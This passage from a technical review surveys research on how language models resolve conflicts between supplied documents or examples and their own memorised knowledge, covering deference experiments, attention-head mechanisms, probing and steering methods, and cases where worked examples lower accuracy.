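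In the two-turn test, Claude and Llama followed the false sentence less often when the subject was well known. Claude's rate fell from 95.3% on obscure subjects to 71.7% on well-known ones, and Llama's fell from 84.6% to 53.8%. Gemini's barely changed, from 96.0% to 94.5%. Gemini could resist the false sentence when told to, as the last column shows, so it seems to defer by default.

A reminder within a single message had much less effect on the commercial models. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when the message included its previous answer. The rate fell to 84.0% only when that answer appeared in the conversation as its own earlier reply.

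The earlier reply may not have caused this drop. Unlike the other prompts, the two-turn prompt also told the model that a new source disagreed, which could have made a model more cautious even without an earlier reply. The own-knowledge instruction combined an order with a warning about errors, so its effect may not come from the order alone.

Another problem was that some of the false sentences were absurd, because Jeripity Venkata drew the wrong answers at random from the same category. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BC, was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. A model may reject such a claim because it is absurd, without firmly remembering the right answer. After removing the 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the false sentence on its own, Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had a weaker but still significant effect in the two-turn test.

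Scoring used simple text matching that ignored words shorter than six letters, so it could miss a correct short surname. The models had also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document. On the rest, following the false sentence replaced one wrong answer with another, which isn't over-deference. But in the single-message test, knowing the right answer gave little protection. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98.2% of the questions it had answered correctly and 98.3% of those it had got wrong. Only Llama showed a significant difference, with rates of 56.6% and 83.0%.

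The near-total deference in the first column may also partly reflect how the models interpret the task. If someone writes that Rand Paul's father is Shamshi-Adad I and immediately asks who Rand Paul's father is, it looks like a reading exercise. Many people would answer from the sentence without believing it. A model that does the same may not have accepted the claim either, and it might treat a dubious web page differently.

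### Tasks that need different sources

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested instructions more carefully in *Task Matters*. They used questions with at least two acceptable answers in real sources, such as how the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, formed. They first established which answer a model gave consistently from memory. Then they supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, a passage that supported another real answer, or an implausible passage written by a language model, such as one in which a dance party made the grooves on Phobos.

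They gave the models five types of task:

- copy the answer from the passage
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from memory alone and ignore the passage
- give both the remembered answer and the passage's answer
- answer from two conflicting passages, with no instruction about which source to prefer

Contradictions made little difference to copying but lowered scores on the other tasks. The largest drop came when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its memory, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. ClashEval also found that plausible contradictions misled models more often than implausible ones.

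The 33.7% is much higher than the rate in Jeripity Venkata's result, where GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. The models differ, but the material probably matters more. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences that stated a randomly chosen wrong answer. Sun and colleagues used whole passages that supported an acceptable answer, so a model that followed them was disobeying the instruction but not necessarily accepting a falsehood. A user who asked for the model's own view would still have reason to complain, because the answer came from the passage.

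Sun and colleagues also tried to make the passages more persuasive. Adding an explanation of why the passage differed from the model's answer improved performance on tasks that depended on the passage but hurt it on tasks that depended on memory. Repeating the passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation helped at least as much on the passage tasks and hurt less on the memory tasks. On tasks that called for both answers, the remaining errors tended to favour whichever answer appeared more often.

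### Supplied rules that define the right answer

Sometimes the supplied material determines what counts as a correct answer. If a card game's rulebook ranks twos above aces, or a contract counts a delivery as late after ten days, the model's memory of other games and contracts is irrelevant. The same is true of a logic exercise with odd premises. A model that answers from memory in these cases, instead of from the supplied rules, defers too little.

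The passage-only task in *Task Matters* comes close to this situation because it instructed models to ignore their own beliefs. All six models tested did worse when the passage contradicted those beliefs. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with its memory. It was also the newest and most capable of the six, so greater ability had not removed the problem.

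Jeripity Venkata found that the model almost always followed a similar instruction, but that test only required it to repeat a name from a single sentence. Sun and colleagues' questions often required the model to rephrase the passage or draw an inference from it. Each extra step probably gives the model another chance to use a remembered fact instead of the supplied one. If so, models should have more trouble applying an unusual rule through several steps than looking up an unusual fact. Neither experiment varied the number of steps, so this is a guess.

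Researchers often have a language model grade other models' answers against a key, and the grader has to apply the key even where it conflicts with the model's own answer. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grading of 50 answers with that of human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. Kappa was 0.90 between the humans and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans.

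In one case, the question was whether someone can treat a toothache at home, and the key answer was yes. The passage recommended motor oil and sandpaper, and the answer being marked was also yes but repeated this advice. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. This was a marking error because the answer matched the key, though the same reaction would be sensible if a patient had asked the question. Fifty answers are a small sample, but such errors could distort studies of deference, since a model that follows a strange document may lose marks for it. Sun and colleagues switched most of their tasks to multiple choice for this reason.

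### A user's claim against a document's

Most experiments set one outside source against the model's memory, but in a conversation the user may also assert an answer. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and school arithmetic. Each prompt attributed a right or wrong answer to the user, to a document, to both or to neither.

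They then estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct final answer. For GPT-4o on the everyday questions, knowing the answer unaided multiplied the odds by about 70, a correct claim from a document by about 11, and a correct claim from the user by about 8. The ratio of the user's figure to the document's is 0.75, and any ratio below 1 means that documents had more influence.

Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. The preference was mild, with an average ratio of 0.895, where a ratio below 1 favors documents. This preference grew with the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Llama models favored users before this training, with an average ratio of 1.19, and documents after it, with an average of 0.85.

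The preference nearly disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced their stock sentences with natural claims written for each question. The average ratio rose to 0.97 on everyday questions and 0.99 on arithmetic. In realistic text, the wording of a claim may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a user or a document.

The models had more trouble telling correct claims from wrong ones. They accepted a correct claim over their own wrong answer 78% to 90% of the time, depending on the source and question set, but kept their own correct answer when given a wrong claim only 31% to 41% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 66.1% of the questions right on its own. Correct claims raised this to 96.7%, and wrong ones cut it to 10.7%.

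These results probably exaggerate the problem for a model that has time to think. Most of the models had to reply immediately with a single letter, so they couldn't check an arithmetic claim by working it out. When Qwen3-8B reasoned first, its own answer accounted for 57% of the combined influence of the three sources on the arithmetic questions, compared with 26% without reasoning. The claims also came without the evidence that a real document or user might provide.

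Instructions helped here too, but less than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode kept right answers 56.5% of the time, up from 45.3%, and still accepted correct claims about as often. Telling it to rely only on the user lowered the rate at which it kept right answers to 33.2%.

### Predictors that hold up and predictors that don't

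In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) checked how far such findings generalize by testing 31 open-weight models from four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral). They repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu and colleagues. A typical prompt gave London as the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. The main test had 47,299 such prompts about 218 countries, and smaller sets covered athletes, books, companies and official languages.

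The evidence was strongest for **coherence**. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the passage's answer more often, with a median increase of 19 points and a maximum of 57. Length alone may explain part of this in the Pythia models. Adding 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells after the false sentence raised the rate at which one Pythia model followed that sentence from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered the rate by up to 39 points in some other models, so length can't explain the increase across all four families.

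**Repetition** also favours the supplied answer in every experiment that varied it. In the Pythia models, a second copy of the false sentence raised the rate of following it to between 85% and 97%. **Instructions** about which source to use consistently shift the answer in the intended direction, though by very different amounts. **Plausibility** makes models more likely to follow a passage in both ClashEval and the memory tasks of *Task Matters*, but models told to rely on the passage showed no strong preference for the more plausible one.

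A model's confidence in its own answer seems to be a sound predictor, but the usual substitute, the popularity of the subject, is less reliable. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages on both sides, it kept its remembered answer about 80% of the time on the best-known subjects. Popularity also mattered clearly for four of the five models Jeripity Venkata tested. But Fouilhé and colleagues found the expected pattern in only 17 of 31 models, and not in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so it may have learned even obscure capitals well enough that popularity no longer matters. Fouilhé and colleagues also had to estimate popularity from general word frequencies, which may not match the training text.

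The evidence on **changeability**, or how often the true answer to a question changes, is unsettled. In the DynamicQA experiments that Augenstein describes, changeability predicted resistance to a document better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata gives the sizes of the correlations as 0.27 for changeability and 0.10 for popularity. Jeripity Venkata also used the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry as a similar measure, and it predicted nothing once popularity was taken into account. But that test had little chance of finding an effect, because most of its questions were about fixed facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit count covered the subject's whole entry rather than the fact in question.

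**Larger models** tend to rely more on memory than smaller models trained in a similar way. On familiar questions, Longpre and colleagues saw the memorization ratio rise from under 15% to at least 50% as T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion weights. Fouilhé and colleagues found the same trend overall, but its strength varied greatly between model families. The trend doesn't hold across differently trained models, since Claude and GPT-5.5 defer almost completely to a single sentence.

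**Assistant training** had opposite effects in two model families. It made the Qwen3 models rely on memory 12.7 percentage points less often on average, while the Ministral models tuned to follow instructions relied on it 20.9 points more often. The **order of passages** also has no consistent effect across models. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT slightly favoured the first passage, while Llama2-7B strongly favoured the last. Llama2-7B's memorization ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its memory came first and 82.8% when it came second.

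Small changes in phrasing can outweigh most of these factors. Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B prompts that contained a false statement about a capital. When they used a plain question-and-answer format, the model never gave the capital it remembered. When they had it complete a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of", it gave the remembered capital 95.0% of the time. An experimenter who tried only one of these phrasings could have concluded either that the model always defers to its context or that it almost never does. The researchers fed all the models raw text without the formatting that chat systems use, so a finished chatbot may be less sensitive to phrasing.

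## How copying and recall compete inside the model

Some parts of a model copy text from the context, while others supply facts stored in the weights. These parts can support different answers at the same time, so a small change of phrasing can switch the model from a document's answer to the one it remembers. Researchers can read each part's contribution from activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. They can also remove or alter a contribution and see whether the answer changes, which is much better evidence that the contribution matters than reading it alone.

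### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the context as a long list of numbers, and each of its layers adds adjustments to these lists. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then converts the scores into probabilities.

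Two kinds of component make the adjustments. **Attention heads** move information from earlier positions to later ones. At each position, a head measures how well every earlier position matches a pattern set by training, and adds information from the best matches to the current list. **Feed-forward layers** work on one position at a time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes research that treats these layers as memories, in which a pattern in the list acts as a key and the layer adds the information that training linked to it.

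Copying usually takes two heads, as Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) explain in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. A "previous-token head" records at each position which token came just before it. In a later layer, an "induction head" matches the current token against those records. If the text has contained "A B" and now reaches "A" again, the induction head finds the position of "B", where the record is "A", and raises the score of "B".

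Suppose a model has to continue this prompt: "The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is". In simplified form, the competition runs as follows:

1. At "London", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "is".
2. At the final "is", an induction head matches that record and raises the score of "London".
3. At the word "Poland", feed-forward layers in the middle of the network add stored facts about the country.
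4. Later layers carry the relevant fact to the final position and raise the score of "Warsaw".
5. The model converts the two totals into probabilities.

The odds depend only on the difference between the scores:

P(London) / P(Warsaw) = e^(score of London − score of Warsaw)

If London scores 12 and Warsaw 10, the odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, in favour of London. If the stored fact then adds 3 to Warsaw's score, the odds become about 2.7 to 1 in favour of Warsaw. Adding to a score multiplies the odds, as a likelihood ratio does in Bayes' rule, so a calibrated model would copy more strongly from reliable text. But an induction head responds to a match, and a false sentence can match as well as a true one, so any adjustment for reliability has to come from elsewhere in the model.

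A model can also make the opposite mistake and ignore the passage. Jeripity Venkata describes two faults that other researchers have identified in such models. Copying heads can lose the passage's content as the model writes, or feed-forward layers can overwrite that content with a remembered fact.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), another survey, notes that induction heads emerge in training just as the ability to learn from context rises sharply. That timing is only correlational evidence that the heads matter, but removing them eliminates most of this ability, according to research summarised in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). The same paper cites a 2023 finding that copying ability falls almost steadily as researchers remove more heads, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it.

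### Copying from false demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave the first full account of how models copy from false demonstrations. They tested models on 14 text-classification datasets, with tasks such as deciding whether a sentence of financial news is positive or negative, and gave them up to 40 demonstrations. In the main test, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so all the positive sentences might be labelled "negative".

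GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct demonstrations and 37.4% after false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the same wrong label that the demonstrations used. This suggests it was copying, since a confused model would have spread its errors over all the labels.

To find where this happened, Halawi and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an earlier layer's output as if the model had stopped there. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false demonstrations, but it diverged sharply at what the researchers call the critical layer. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the divergence happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it happened somewhere between layers 13 and 17.

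After the critical layer, further processing made the answers worse if the demonstrations were false. The researchers call this overthinking, because the model would have been more accurate if it had stopped early. They then switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured its average accuracy:

| Parts switched off | After false demonstrations | After correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
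| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Feed-forward layers | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Late attention heads caused most of the accuracy loss from false demonstrations in GPT-J. The pattern was weaker in GPT2-XL and almost absent in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, where switching off the late heads lowered accuracy after false demonstrations from 45.2% to 44.4%. Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most datasets when the demonstrations were correct, so false labels can't be the only reason accuracy falls in the late layers.

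The researchers then looked for individual heads that copy false labels. An ordinary induction head matches a repeated token, but the heads they found match a category. In one toy task, the demonstrations labelled vegetables as "sport". When the new item was "beet", such a head gave weight to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and so raised the score of "sport". Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads and identify them with a score:

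score = attention to labels of same-category examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

The five heads in GPT-J that scored highest on the toy task make up about 1% of its heads. Setting their outputs to zero closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between false and correct demonstrations across the 14 real datasets, and accuracy fell only slightly when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap.

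Removing the five heads shows that they cause part of the copying, which the logit lens cannot establish because it shows only when a wrong answer emerges. Most of the gap remained, though, perhaps because Halawi and colleagues missed other parts that contribute, or because setting outputs to zero disturbed the rest of the model.

### Tests on later models

The newest of the 11 models in *Overthinking the Truth* was Llama-2-7B, from 2023. Fouilhé and colleagues have since found a similar late split in newer models. When they applied the logit lens to their 31 models, including Qwen3 and Ministral, a false capital and the remembered one separated decisively only in the second half of the network. They did not remove any parts of the models, so this result shows only when the split happens.

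In one of the clearest causal tests, Ye and colleagues showed models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and then a new sum. With 16 such examples, Gemma-2 9B followed the false rule 86% of the time. They found six heads that carried the extra "+1" from the examples to the new sum. When they replaced those heads' outputs with outputs from a prompt of correct sums, the model gave the correct answer every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed little.

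Ye and colleagues found similar heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. The same mechanism helps with unusual but legitimate tasks, such as arithmetic in base 8, so removing these heads to stop a model from copying false sums would probably make it worse at following unusual rules that the user wants.

Removing heads has helped less in some other models. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested two Qwen3 and two Llama-3 models on sums with an unknown operator. The models had to infer the operator from demonstrations, one of which was false. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from activations, to detect which operators the models represented. Both the correct and false operators appeared in the early and middle layers, but a strong preference for one over the other formed only in the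 late layers.

Removing the five to ten most involved heads improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms, such as from 50% to 55.5%. In the two largest models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the improvement was at most 5%. Removing random heads slightly reduced accuracy, so the chosen heads do play a small causal role. Memory favoured neither operator in this test, so the conflict was between demonstrations.

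*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for individual units in the late feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B Base that favour the answer from misleading demonstrations. Resetting the 50 strongest candidates to their values without the demonstrations moved the gap between the scores of the true and misleading answers by only 0.07, which would raise the odds of the true answer by about 7%. The paper also tested frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but examined only their answers, so it is not known whether the same mechanism operates in them.

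### Context heads and memory heads

In 2024 Jin and colleagues proposed that some heads promote only what the context contains and others only what the model remembers. If so, a developer could make a model rely on the document by removing the memory heads, or on memory by removing the context heads. Their method tests how each head affects the answer to identify its type, then removes the unwanted heads.

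In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that the division does not hold when the form of the conflict changes. They gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, false statements about capital cities, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage supporting the same false answer. They then removed heads one at a time.

The four heads with the largest effect in the single-sentence test all seemed to support memory, because removing any one of them raised the probability of the false answer by 11 to 18 percentage points. With the coherent passage, two of the four reversed. Removing them lowered the probability of the false answer by 17 and 13 points, so they were now supporting it. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although by Jin and colleagues' definition they would be memory heads in the first test. The reversal is the same under either label.)

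The gains from editing individual heads were also not additive. With the coherent passage, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Li and colleagues raised this to 0.12 with the single most helpful edit and to 0.24 with the top three, but only to 0.14 with the top ten, even though each of the ten helped on its own.

They explain this with a small mathematical model, a transformer with two layers and one head in each. The second head performs both jobs. It copies the token that followed an earlier appearance of the current word, and it also recalls a stored fact about the subject. When the two jobs conflict, the remembered answer wins if:

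e^(C₁) × C₃ < e^(C₂) × C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the copied token and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then promotes the copied answer and the stored fact. If C₁ is 2 and the other three values are 1, copying is stronger than recall, at 7.4 to 2.7. If C₄ then rises to 3, recall is stronger, at 8.2 to 7.4.

Removing the first head also removes the records that the second head needs for copying, so the second head then only recalls facts. A developer who had classified the second head as a context head and removed it too would also delete the remembered answer. Li and colleagues show that ordinary training can produce such a dual-purpose head in a simplified version of this model. This shows one way switching can arise, but real models have many more heads, as well as feed-forward layers, and switching may not always happen this way in them.

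Li and colleagues also designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), a method to cope with switching. It uses four examples to find heads that, when adjusted, help in every type of conflict. The model then runs twice, first to save those heads' outputs and then with scaled copies of the outputs added. Because the saved outputs come from an unedited run, one edit can't distort the next. The table shows how often each model gave the true remembered answer, averaged over six subjects.

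| Method | Gemma-2b, false sentence | Gemma-2b, false passage | Llama-2-7B, false sentence | Llama-2-7B, false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.3% | 0.2% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Jin and colleagues' method | 41.1% | 42.4% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| JuICE | 75.3% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

The older method was almost as good as JuICE for false sentences in Llama-2, so treating heads as specialised was a useful approximation there. In Gemma, however, the older method also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict, from 78.1% to 61.2%, while accuracy with JuICE was 79.1%. JuICE can also push a model towards relying on the context, but someone has to choose the direction.

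### Detecting a conflict from activations

A system would have to detect the conflict before it could choose the direction case by case. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal such a conflict when it writes code. Programmers often use libraries (collections of ready-made functions) whose newer versions drop functions that the model learned in training.

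The researchers asked Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights to solve Python problems. They then repeated each problem with a notice that a function or operator in the model's solution no longer existed. They invented these notices, and in some they asked the model to imagine a language like Python with this one difference.

The largest model still used the supposedly removed function in about 83% of its answers. That is too little deference if the notice defines the task, as it does for the imaginary language. But the notices about Python itself were false, so the model had some reason to doubt them, and these results don't show how often a model would ignore a genuine update.

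Bae and colleagues trained probes on activations from the moment the model began its answer, to tell whether it was relying on its memory or on the notice. Probes at the best layers were 97% to 100% accurate on the kind of task they had trained on. But in the code data, half the statements were conflicting and half were true, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting the notice's wording.

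A better test is whether a probe trained on factual questions also works on code. At most layers, its accuracy on code was close to 50%, the same as guessing. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 80.65% at one layer and 72.7% at the next. This could be an early sign that the model represents conflict in a general way, but picking the best of 32 layers makes the result look stronger than it is. A monitor would need to work on new tasks without anyone knowing in advance which layer to read.

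The researchers also tried to change the model's answers by steering, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the activations. They took the average difference between activations with and without a conflict, kept the part that lay along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it. When they used the probe trained on factual questions to steer the 8-billion-weight model as it wrote code, they changed which source it relied on in 12.6% of cases. They describe this figure in the abstract as an improvement over a random baseline, but list it in the results table as the raw success rate.

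The best overall success rate in any test was 23.1%, far below the accuracy of the probes. A probe can be accurate by detecting information that has little influence on the model's answer, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses that information.

Other researchers report more general controls. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues, who trained models to choose between context and memory and found a single direction in one layer that worked like a dial between the two. The paper's own finding is that it is easier to push a model into copying than into recall. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports a direction that works across different kinds of conflict. Its method finds the layer where activations with and without a conflict point in the most different directions, and computes:

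new activation = old activation + α × v

Here v is the average difference between the two sets of activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the shift. Other methods adjust the final word probabilities instead of the activations.

### Injecting a conflict

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied models that reason before they answer. Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B. In a typical prompt, they claimed that New York is the capital of France and then asked for France's capital.

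To measure how strongly a model represented each answer, they took its activations at many points in the reasoning and inserted each into a separate prompt that began "Sure, I'll tell you about". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. The final measure was the share of points where Paris was present minus the share where New York was.

In Gemma, this figure was 0.45 when the prompt made no claim, −0.22 when it attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 when it attributed the claim to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Llama's figure moved in the same direction but by less. The activations therefore reflected the source's reliability to some degree, although even an anonymous post had a large effect on Gemma.

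The researchers then checked whether these representations affect the answer. During Llama's reasoning, they added an activation that encoded the answer it had not chosen. This flipped 28% of the final answers, compared with 4.6% for random noise and 6.5% for an unrelated activation. When they forced the model to write the same reasoning as before, so that only the activations differed, 19% still flipped. This is good evidence that the representations help cause the answer.

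It is harder to establish whether the model detects the conflict itself. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues scored each response by how strongly both answers were present at once. When told to trust the user, Llama gave the user's false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it gave the false answer in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict cases. Llama therefore followed both instructions more closely when the conflict was stronger, but some other difference between the cases could have produced both the stronger conflict and the closer obedience.

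To test for a causal effect, researchers took cases where the model had given its remembered answer and injected activations for both answers, without changing the written reasoning. This flipped 10.3% of answers when the model was instructed to trust the user, but only 1.4% when the instruction opposed the flip. The researchers conclude that the model tracks conflict between the answers and responds by relying more on the instruction.

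The injection clearly caused the flips, but that explanation for the difference is less certain. An instruction to trust the user may already have left the remembered answer with a smaller lead, so the same push would flip more answers even if the model did not track conflict. Across all of Llama's prompts, the remembered answer's lead on the researchers' measure was 0.12 with that instruction and 0.26 with the opposite one. Comparing cases where the remembered answer started with the same lead would help separate the two explanations.

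## When worked examples in the prompt mislead

The writer of a worked example usually wants the model to take one or two things from it, such as the layout of the answer, but the model may take the format, the task, the specific content, and a mood or persona.

Suppose a garden centre uses a model to answer customers' emails, and the prompt includes three sample replies about ailing roses. One reads, "Yellow leaves: too little water. Water daily." The other two are just as curt and give the same advice for limp stems and dropped buds. A new customer writes that a cactus inherited from a parent has gone soft, and asks what the centre charges for repotting. The model copies the samples' tone and advice, replying "Soft stem: too little water. Water daily," and doesn't answer the question about repotting.

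This reply copies all four things from the examples. Its format is one clipped line, when the customer needed a price and perhaps some explanation. It repeats the task of diagnosing a plant, which this customer didn't ask for. The content, advice to water daily, would rot a cactus. The brusque persona might suit regular customers but is wrong for someone writing about a parent's plant. The garden centre may still want short replies, so a model that ignored the examples altogether would also fail it.

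### Do the labels matter?

Researchers first argued about the content of demonstrations, particularly the labels. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in classification examples with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. Models seemed to learn from the examples which labels existed, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer, but to choose the answer using what they already knew.

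A year later, experiments on larger models gave different results. Google Research's *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) summarises tests by Jerry Wei and colleagues on seven language tasks. In one version they flipped every label, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". Only large models could follow the flipped labels against their own knowledge. In another version the labels were words unrelated to the task. Google Research reports that small models mostly relied on the ordinary meanings of labels, whereas large ones could learn an arbitrary rule from the examples and gained more from each extra example.

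These results are compatible. Random labels on a two-way task are right about half the time, so a model can't learn a rule from them and loses little by relying on its own knowledge. Consistently flipped labels do follow a rule that the model can learn, as did the false demonstrations that Halawi and colleagues used to find false induction heads.

A large model that follows flipped labels in the prompt's examples may be doing what the user wants, but if the labels come from a faulty data file, it is more likely than a small model to be misled. Google Research found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, strengthened the model's use of prior knowledge more than its ability to learn new rules from examples.

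Correct examples can lower accuracy too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models 32 labelled sentences from film reviews and asked them to classify another. They then rewrote some of the examples, for instance by changing "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" it, and updated the labels so that every example stayed correct. When they rewrote all 32, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B (guessing would score 50%).

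The models may have learned the reversal of meaning as part of the rule and applied it to ordinary sentences. General confusion is a less likely cause, because the models lost little when Qiu and colleagues replaced examples with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The position of the rewritten examples also mattered. With 28 of the 32 examples rewritten, Llama-2-7B scored 72.9% when those 28 were scattered at random and 58.1% when they came last, nearest the question.

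The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models, both from 2026, were almost unaffected on this task. The losses were also smaller on logic puzzles, where the rewriting only added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the hard puzzles still fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it reached with no examples.

### When worked reasoning lowers the score

For harder problems, people often write examples that show the reasoning as well as the answer. These helped earlier models a great deal. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, seem to need them less. DeepSeek was concerned that such examples might hurt the performance of its reasoning model R1, so it evaluated R1 without them.

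One possible explanation was that the standard examples were too crude for the newer models. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested this by supplying much better ones. For each test question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a bank of 114,000 with reasoning written by R1. They tested three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion weights and two models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning.

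Accuracy fell for all five models on both tests. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1% to 5% with one example and 4% to 8% with three. The examples' unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation, because two of the models had learned to reason from R1's writing.

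Wang and colleagues describe two kinds of error, one of which was copying surface steps from an example that only looked similar to the question. In a chemistry case, both the example and the question involved ranking compounds. The example used a simple rule about crowding around a carbon atom, and the model applied an equally crude rule to a different kind of compound, ignoring well-known exceptions.

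Their main illustration of this failure is less convincing. The model was asked about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. In the example, the digits fell into two groups that each summed to about 18, and the model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each sum to 18. That conclusion is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a misapplied shortcut. The digits total 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to differ by a multiple of 11. The difference must be zero because the next candidate, 22, would need four different digits that sum to 7. The model may have reached this step for a bad reason, but any wrong answer must have come from another mistake, such as ignoring that the last digit has to be even.

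In other cases the model failed to transfer the useful idea. One physics example showed how to calculate how far a particle travels before it decays, in three steps: find its lifetime at rest, lengthen that lifetime to account for its speed, and multiply by the speed. The question needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second and got too short a distance. Another example listed every pair of neighbours that a seating rule forbade. The rule in the new question forbade choosing three chairs in a row, but the model ruled out choosing even two in a row.

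Length may also explain part of the loss with several examples. The worked reasoning for AIME averaged about 6,100 tokens per example, and the solution added 750. Three examples would take up more than 20,000 of the model's 32,000 available tokens, leaving much less room for its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues mention that long contexts may cause confusion, but they didn't compare the examples with irrelevant text of the same length.

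### Taking the idea and removing the example

A simple repair is to let the model reason with the example in view, then delete the example and have it answer from the question and its own reasoning. This improved on the ordinary one-example prompt but did not match using no example. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a longer procedure called Insight-to-Solve:

1. The model compares the example question with the new question and notes similarities and differences.
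2. It reads the worked reasoning and extracts only the strategies likely to transfer.
3. It solves the new question with those strategies, without seeing the worked reasoning.

In an extended version, the model then criticises and revises its solution up to three times. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025. The last column gives the result of solving each question 32 times without examples and taking the most common answer.

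| Model | No example | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 44.7% |

The procedure turned a loss into a gain and raised GPT-4.1's score from 34% to 48%. But voting did slightly better on this test, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it used a roughly comparable number of passes over the question. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra computation rather than the examples. A fairer test would run the same steps with unrelated examples.

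### Why another study found that one example helped

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, had reported nearly the opposite a few months earlier. They tested some of the same DeepSeek models on AIME 2024:

| Examples | R1-1.5B | R1-7B | R1-14B | R1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| One | 13.3% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 56.7% |
| Two | 3.3% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
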